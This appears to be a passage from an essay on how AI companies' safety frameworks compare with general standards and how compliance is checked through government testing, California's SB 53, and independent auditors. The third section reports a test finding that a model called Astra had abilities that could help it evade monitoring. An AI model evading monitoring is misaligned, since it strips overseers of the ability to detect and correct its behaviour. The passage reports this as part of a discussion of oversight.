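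The frameworks also showed strengths in the comparison. Several use quick tests to trigger deeper ones, a practice the general standards rarely mention. Some provide for outside testing or have channels for reporting serious incidents. The general standards are also abstract, and they change slowly because ISO reviews its standards only every five years. OpenAI replaced its framework after 16 months, and the new one was already out of date 16 months later.

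The memo compares texts, so it can't show that companies which follow the standards have fewer accidents. Three of its 23 authors worked at SaferAI, which also grades frameworks, and several others at standards organisations, so they may be inclined to favour standards. Still, their main recommendations are modest and mostly don't require new science. They want companies to justify their thresholds, define what they mean by risk, and decide in advance how they would respond to each test result. OpenAI has similarly said that standards could create shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

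### Who will do the checking

Until recently, companies mostly checked their own compliance. OpenAI wrote in its November statement that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release, but only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Government testers can examine models more closely than most outsiders, though sometimes only briefly. According to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have enough time to finish testing the model as an agent.

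California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This uncertainty led to a dispute in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and therefore the law, with the release of a new coding model. OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

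A fair appraisal would also check which document the law covers. OpenAI has designated a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU Code. This text overlaps with the Preparedness Framework only in some areas, so OpenAI might break a promise in one document without violating the other. An appraiser has to read both to know which promises OpenAI could be fined for breaking.

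Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less. A breach is much harder to prove when a company has promised to review alerts "as appropriate" than when it has promised to review them within 30 minutes. Regulators could limit this problem by setting minimum contents for a framework, as the EU Code does. Appraisers can help by giving credit for precise promises, even when a company sometimes fails to keep them.

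Professional auditors should soon play a larger part. Audits in Illinois are due to start in 2028, and California adopted a law on AI auditors in 2026. For Astra, an auditor with access to company records could establish which training runs continued between 7 August and 1 September, whether each met the new security rules, and when OpenAI decided what would count as a sufficient safeguard. Logs and emails probably record these facts. But the auditor would need help from security experts to judge whether the Critical threshold is in the right place, and those experts would often have worked for one of the companies.

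The check on authorship therefore applies to auditors too. If a company chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a more lenient one next year, the audit deserves some of the suspicion that readers of Faggion and colleagues might feel about an implant guideline sponsored by five manufacturers. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors, or by requiring them to publish who paid them, which records they asked for and which ones the company refused to provide.
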